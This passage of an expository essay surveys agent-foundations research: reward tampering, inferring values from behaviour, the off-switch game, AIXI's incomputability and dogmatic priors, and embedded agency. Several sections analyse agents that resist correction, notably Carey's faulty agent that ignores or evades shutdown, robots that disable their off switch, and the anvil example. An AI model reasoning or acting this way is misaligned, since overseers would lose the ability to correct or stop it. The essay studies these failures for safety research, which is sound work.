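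The rule works only if the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is unaltered and at least one action satisfies the rule. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the predictions on a few states that the makers know are free of tampering. Two such states were enough in a toy model with 20 states and 10 utility functions. In that model, a reward maximizer always chose a state with a false maximum reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it does not show that the rule works over a longer interaction.

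### Inferring values from behavior

Even an agent that cannot influence its learning needs evidence that distinguishes one set of values from another. A note in an envelope might provide this evidence, but human behavior does not without further assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person by a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into behavior. They show that any reward function can explain any behavior, given a suitable planner.

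Suppose someone eats chocolate every day. They may want chocolate and act rationally, want to avoid it and choose wrongly every time, or want nothing and act mechanically. Watching them for longer would not tell the agent which is true, because all three explanations would still fit even if it knew what they would do in every situation.

A preference for simple explanations does not settle which explanation of a person's behavior is right either. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behavior the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation. Some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because they require little more than a description of the behavior itself, while a realistic account of human biases is longer. Program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument is only semi-formal, but Armstrong and Mindermann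 argue that it holds for any reasonable language. An agent with a Solomonoff prior would therefore still need what they call normative assumptions, about what people want or how they make mistakes, and its makers would have to put these into V. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

Assuming that people act rationally does not always reveal their goal either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an assistant that watches a person take an action that is optimal under two possible goals. Suppose the goals are equally likely, and the action is the only best one under the true goal but one of the two best under the other. If the person chooses at random between equally good actions, seeing this one raises the probability of the true goal from 1/2 to only 2/3.

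### Deference and the off switch

A value learner asks for information only while the expected benefit outweighs the loss from asking. In the envelope example, where reading lowers utility by 0.1, the agent acts without reading once the probability of A exceeds 0.9. The same reasoning applies when people want to correct an AI, which Yudkowsky calls the "problem of fully updated deference". If the agent has learned what it can from them, uncertainty about its values no longer gives it a reason to let them overrule it.

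*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the case for relying on uncertainty. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot wants what the person wants but is unsure whether the action would be good for them. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

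When people make mistakes, however, the robot sometimes does better to act without asking. Suppose the action is worth 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and the person decides wrongly 10% of the time. If the robot is 80% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.7, so it asks. If it is 95% sure, acting is worth 0.9 and asking 0.85, so it acts. The threshold is again 90% confidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

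Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem either, because the robot would then be of little use. They also note that the person is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

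If the robot's confidence is justified, this may be what the person would want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it is not. Its example uses a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI tries to maximize a person's reward while learning what that reward is. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. Both cases are equally likely, and only the person knows which is true. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the AI counts the −50 as +54.

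A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person advises. This causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the overall expected result is negative. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI expects to do better by ignoring it. The off-switch theorem does not apply, since it assumes that the AI reasons correctly from the evidence about the person's reward. The faulty AI does not have the right reward function among its candidates, so no evidence can lead it to that function.

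If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can achieve an expected result of 0.9. But a faulty AI will, if it can, avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore wants a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system has serious errors, and that the AI has no incentive to disable. Carey thinks a value learner could have such a module but does not show how to build one.

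## What the ideal agent leaves out: computation and its own place in the world

The formulas in Box 10 define the best action as if computing it took no time and needed no physical machine. A real agent has limited computing power and is a physical object in the world it acts on. It can therefore have faults that the formulas don't represent, such as Carey's programming error.

### Intractable and incomputable

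Bostrom's own objection to the ideal agent is that it needs too much computing power. A single monitor of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. That number has more than 300,000 digits and exceeds the number of computations expected to take place in the observable universe. The agent would have to consider each of these states and much else.

The early chapters of *Superintelligence* describe the same "combinatorial explosion" in the first AI programs. In a system with five axioms and one rule of inference, a program can find a five-line proof by checking all 3,125 combinations. A 50-line proof has about 9 × 10³⁴ combinations. Such problems are intractable, meaning they require too much computation to solve by brute force in practice, but a large enough computer could still solve them.

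AIXI is incomputable, which means that no computer of any size could calculate its choices. Calculating the Solomonoff weight of a history requires knowing every program that produces it. A computer can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one that has produced the history so far, and the total will rise toward the right value. But some programs will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever produce anything more. If a short one later produces the history, it could reverse the ranking of two actions.

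Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, measure how incomputable AIXI is. Some incomputable quantities are "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has come close. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise it cannot guide practical research. AIXI does not meet this standard by default, because when two actions have exactly the same value, which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so the agent never settles on either action.

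An approximate version avoids this by accepting any action whose value is within some small margin of the best. For an agent with a finite lifespan, like those in Box 10, the approximate version is limit computable. For an endless lifespan, Leike and Hutter also had to change how AIXI counts reward. The original definition counts only rewards in histories that never break off, so AIXI would choose a tiny reward in a world that continues forever with no further reward over a reward of 1 in a world that then ends. If rewards are counted as they arrive, the approximate agent is limit computable for an endless lifespan too. One can therefore run it for any length of time and interrupt it at any point for its current answer, but that answer is not guaranteed to be near the ideal.

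Calculation also raises a problem that more computing power would not solve. Bostrom points out in an endnote that if each step of calculating is itself an action, the agent has to evaluate that step before taking it. Evaluating it takes further calculation, which the agent must evaluate in turn, so it never starts. The makers can break the regress by having some calculations run automatically, but the formulas don't show which ones are worth the resources they use.

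Ideal Bayesian agents also know everything that follows from their beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a real agent could know the exact laws and starting conditions of its world and still be unable to work out most of the consequences. It would be uncertain about mathematics as well as about facts. Treating each new proof as an observation does not fix this. No computable set of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, and if an agent updates on proof after proof, its beliefs may swing back and forth without settling. In 2016, Garrabrant and others introduced logical induction, a weaker standard that requires, roughly, only that nobody can exploit the agent's probabilities with bets that are quick to compute. A program can meet this standard, but the theory does not cover how to act on beliefs.

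### What "optimal" means for AIXI

Even with unlimited computation, AIXI can act badly if its prior is bad. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy, however foolish, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior does this by assigning a high probability to AIXI being punished if it deviates from the policy.

Suppose the policy is a lazy routine that earns an average reward of 0.2 per cycle, when the agent could earn 1 by doing something else. The rigged prior gives a probability of about 91% to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the routine, but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. The other 9% goes to an ordinary mixture of all computable worlds. The agent never deviates, because deviating is worth at most 0.09, compared with 0.2 for the routine. It also can't discover its mistake,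 because both hypotheses predict the same percepts as long as it keeps to the routine. It would deviate only if the routine's expected reward fell to about 0.1 or less.

Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". It still gives every computable world some weight, as a universal prior must. The universal computer behind it is not very different from a normal one, since in this example a program written for the normal computer needs at most four extra bits to run on the rigged one. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each bit predicted correctly, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while guessing by coin flip would get half.

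The result undermines the usual claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI is guaranteed the top score on Legg's measure of intelligence only if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Otherwise it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and under some priors doing nothing scores close to the maximum. AIXI was also called optimal because no agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the alternatives.

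AIXI still maximizes expected reward under its own prior, because Hutter defined it that way. Bostrom's term "optimality notion" is defensible in this sense, but such optimality does not guarantee that the agent will do well.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that dogmatic priors are unnatural choices, and they hope their examples will help in the search for a natural universal computer. An earlier attempt to define one failed. Requiring the computer to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine must still be chosen. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike describes a limit-computable agent that does this and eventually does well on average in any computable environment. However, it sometimes takes actions it believes are very likely to be disastrous. Falling into a trap can also satisfy this criterion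 for doing well, since every action is optimal once nothing the agent does makes a difference.

Dogmatic priors also bear on Bostrom's prediction that a reward maximizer will take over its reward signal. If the policy is honest work that earns a reasonable reward, a suitable prior will keep the agent working and away from the reward channel. This is not much use as a safety measure, because the makers would need a program that already does the work before they could write the prior.

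### An agent outside its world

AIXI is like someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can change the player. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use this comparison in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Demski and Garrabrant also use it, contrasting a player called Alexei with Emmy, a robot inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has to be smaller than her world, so she cannot hold even one complete model of it, let alone a model of every world that might be real.

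AIXI avoids the problem of size by having unlimited memory, but it still cannot represent itself. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is incomputable explains why. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's choices. Another program could then use it to create an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as AIXI acts as predicted, and 1 in every cycle after AIXI first deviates. AIXI gives some weight to every program, so suppose it gives this one a weight of 1/1,000. While AIXI acts as predicted, it receives nothing, and it eventually expects less than 1/1,000 per cycle from continuing. It expects at least 1/1,000 per cycle from deviating, because there is at least that much chance that it would receive 1 in every cycle from then on. AIXI would therefore deviate and make the prediction wrong, so no program can calculate its choices. Since all of AIXI's hypotheses are programs, none of them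 can describe a world that contains AIXI.

Demski and Garrabrant note that even in a world too complex for any program to model exactly, AIXI's predictions would be nearly as good as those of the best program. But the known guarantees about its actions require the true world to be one of its hypotheses. They object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than its world, and an agent inside the world has to succeed some other way. They don't object to the amount of computation AIXI would need, since a theory can be useful without being practical.

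In a well-known thought experiment, AIXI controls a robot, has 100 cycles left, and earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle. Someone offers it a reward of 1 in the next cycle for dropping an anvil on a gray box, which contains the computer that runs AIXI. If the agent expects to keep earning 0.5 in each later cycle, dropping the anvil is worth 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, and refusing is worth 50, so it drops the anvil.

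AIXI might not make this mistake. Some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing percepts once the anvil falls, and the AIXI equation assigns no value to a history that breaks off. A 1% probability for those programs would be enough to make the agent refuse. It might also consider a program in which its actions have no effect after the anvil falls. But no hypothesis can include the actual reason for caution, which is that the box computes the agent's choices. AIXI has never been destroyed, so its experience contains no direct evidence of what would happen if it were. Its makers could punish it for going near the box, and it would then avoid the box because of the punishment.

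Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask what should replace Solomonoff's theory for an agent computed by its environment. The hypotheses could include only programs that contain the agent, rather than all programs. Nobody had a general way to identify these programs or to define a simplicity prior over them. They also give a practical reason to distrust a neat boundary between a system and its surroundings. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary algorithm tasked with building an oscillator used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts the designers thought relevant.

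Bostrom acknowledges the boundary problem in an endnote, where he says that a real agent is physical and that interference can alter it. This qualifies his claim that AI-OUM has no reason to replace its utility function. Although the formula may fix the function, a machine stores it in memory, where a fault or a person could change it. His version with possible worlds is also better able than AIXI to deal with the anvil, because a complete world includes the gray box and what it does. The agent can therefore assign low utility to worlds in which somebody crushes the box.

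### Choosing an action from the inside

Complete worlds raise a different problem because they also include the agent's own choice. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. AI-VL's formula uses P(w | E, y), which assumes that the agent takes action y. If the agent understands itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, and calculating what would happen if it did means dividing zero by zero.

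An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse and take the $5. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it proved the statement "if I take the $5, I earn 5, and if I take the $10, I earn 0", it would take the $5 and earn 5. The second half of the statement would also be true, because in standard logic an if-then claim is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By a theorem of Martin Löb, a system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

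AIXI does not have these problems, because each of its hypotheses specifies what would happen after every action and none predicts what the agent will do. Dewey's formulas require the agent to predict its later actions, though not the one it is choosing now. Treating the agent as part of the world therefore gives up the feature of AIXI that made actions easy to compare.

### When the agent's concepts change

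Bostrom also worries that the formula needs a fixed list of possible worlds. A real agent may come to think of possibilities not on its list, or to describe the world in terms its makers never considered. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what then happens to the agent's goal. Suppose the goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the definition may no longer refer to anything in the model.

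De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. His example is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. De Blanc's program searches for a translation that lets each model predict the other's behavior as accurately as possible. The best translation in ten runs matched the ends of the four-position model with the same ends of the five-position model, and divided the new model's middle position almost equally between the old model's two middle positions, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it becomes intractable for large models.

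AIXI's goal stays the same however its model of the world changes, because the reward is part of its percepts and the set of possible percepts is fixed. The same is true of an observation-utility maximizer. Bostrom moved from interaction histories to possible worlds so that the agent could care about a mess it cannot see, but this makes the agent's goal depend on how it describes the world. A value learner has this problem with its value criterion too. If V refers to a note in an envelope, the agent has to find the envelope in a model that may describe the world only as a quantum state.

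Demski and Garrabrant are somewhat encouraging about this. They suggest that everything people value belongs to high-level descriptions of the world, and that people keep their values when theories of physics change because they never defined those values in terms of physics. But this leaves open how to connect a high-level description to the low-level one an AI might use, and what should happen if the high-level description itself changes.

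### Repairs and their limits

Most attempts to put AIXI inside its world begin by letting it consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) does this with an imaginary device, an oracle, that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program could contradict the oracle by asking whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random, with yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong.

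In the same year, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used such an oracle to build a reflective version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, and the agent itself is no harder to compute than they are, so it can give a positive probability to the world it is in. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied the idea to several agents in 2016. Each agent needs to give some probability to what the others will actually do, even though the others are also reasoning about it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the full version of their paper, corrects and extends the proofs. If each agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts on it for a while, the agents approach an equilibrium in which none can gain much by changing its strategy alone, even if they start without knowing the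 rules of the game.

A suitable oracle is limit computable, so a computer can approximate reflective AIXI with a series of improving answers. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach underappreciated. They think its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about a machine that improves its own intelligence.

Wyeth and Hutter also study a more direct fix, "joint AIXI", which uses a single Solomonoff prior to predict the whole interaction history, including the agent's own actions. The agent's real actions come from a process outside its hypotheses, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. In one test, the world copies each action back as the next percept. A person would soon notice the pattern, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident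 of it.

The failure depends on how the agent handles Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It is an open question whether it can also learn environments that involve chance. It is also unknown whether the version without rescaling would ever fail in practice, because the harmful sequences are incomputable and joint AIXI might never choose one.

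*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and treats the agent and its environment as one program. It introduces a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions, which are averages over programs that can consult the oracle. This approach excludes programs that never produce an answer, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary answers. But it limits how many steps ahead the agent can plan, and it requires all agents that use the oracle to have the same prior.

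Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose it plays a game against an exact copy of itself, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. The same reasoning can make dogmatic beliefs worse. The agent may treat the act of deviating from its usual policy as strong evidence that it lives in a world with little reward, and so never deviate.

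The new agents are incomputable, and they can predict one another consistently only if they all share an oracle. Any practical approximation would probably again exclude the true world from its hypotheses. How an agent could safely change its own goals also remains an open problem. None of the proposals for agents that choose actions removes the need for unlimited computation, although limit-computable ones can be approximated.

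None of them addresses value learning either, because all these agents maximize reward. One could replace the reward with AI-VL's average over candidate utility functions, and a reflective oracle would then let the value learner consider worlds that contain the learner itself. But the makers would still have to supply V, and the agent would still have to find whatever V refers to. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if the values are supposed to come from humans, a merely decent method of recognizing humans could lead back to wireheading. The agent might do best by creating something easier to satisfy that the method wrongly classifies as human.
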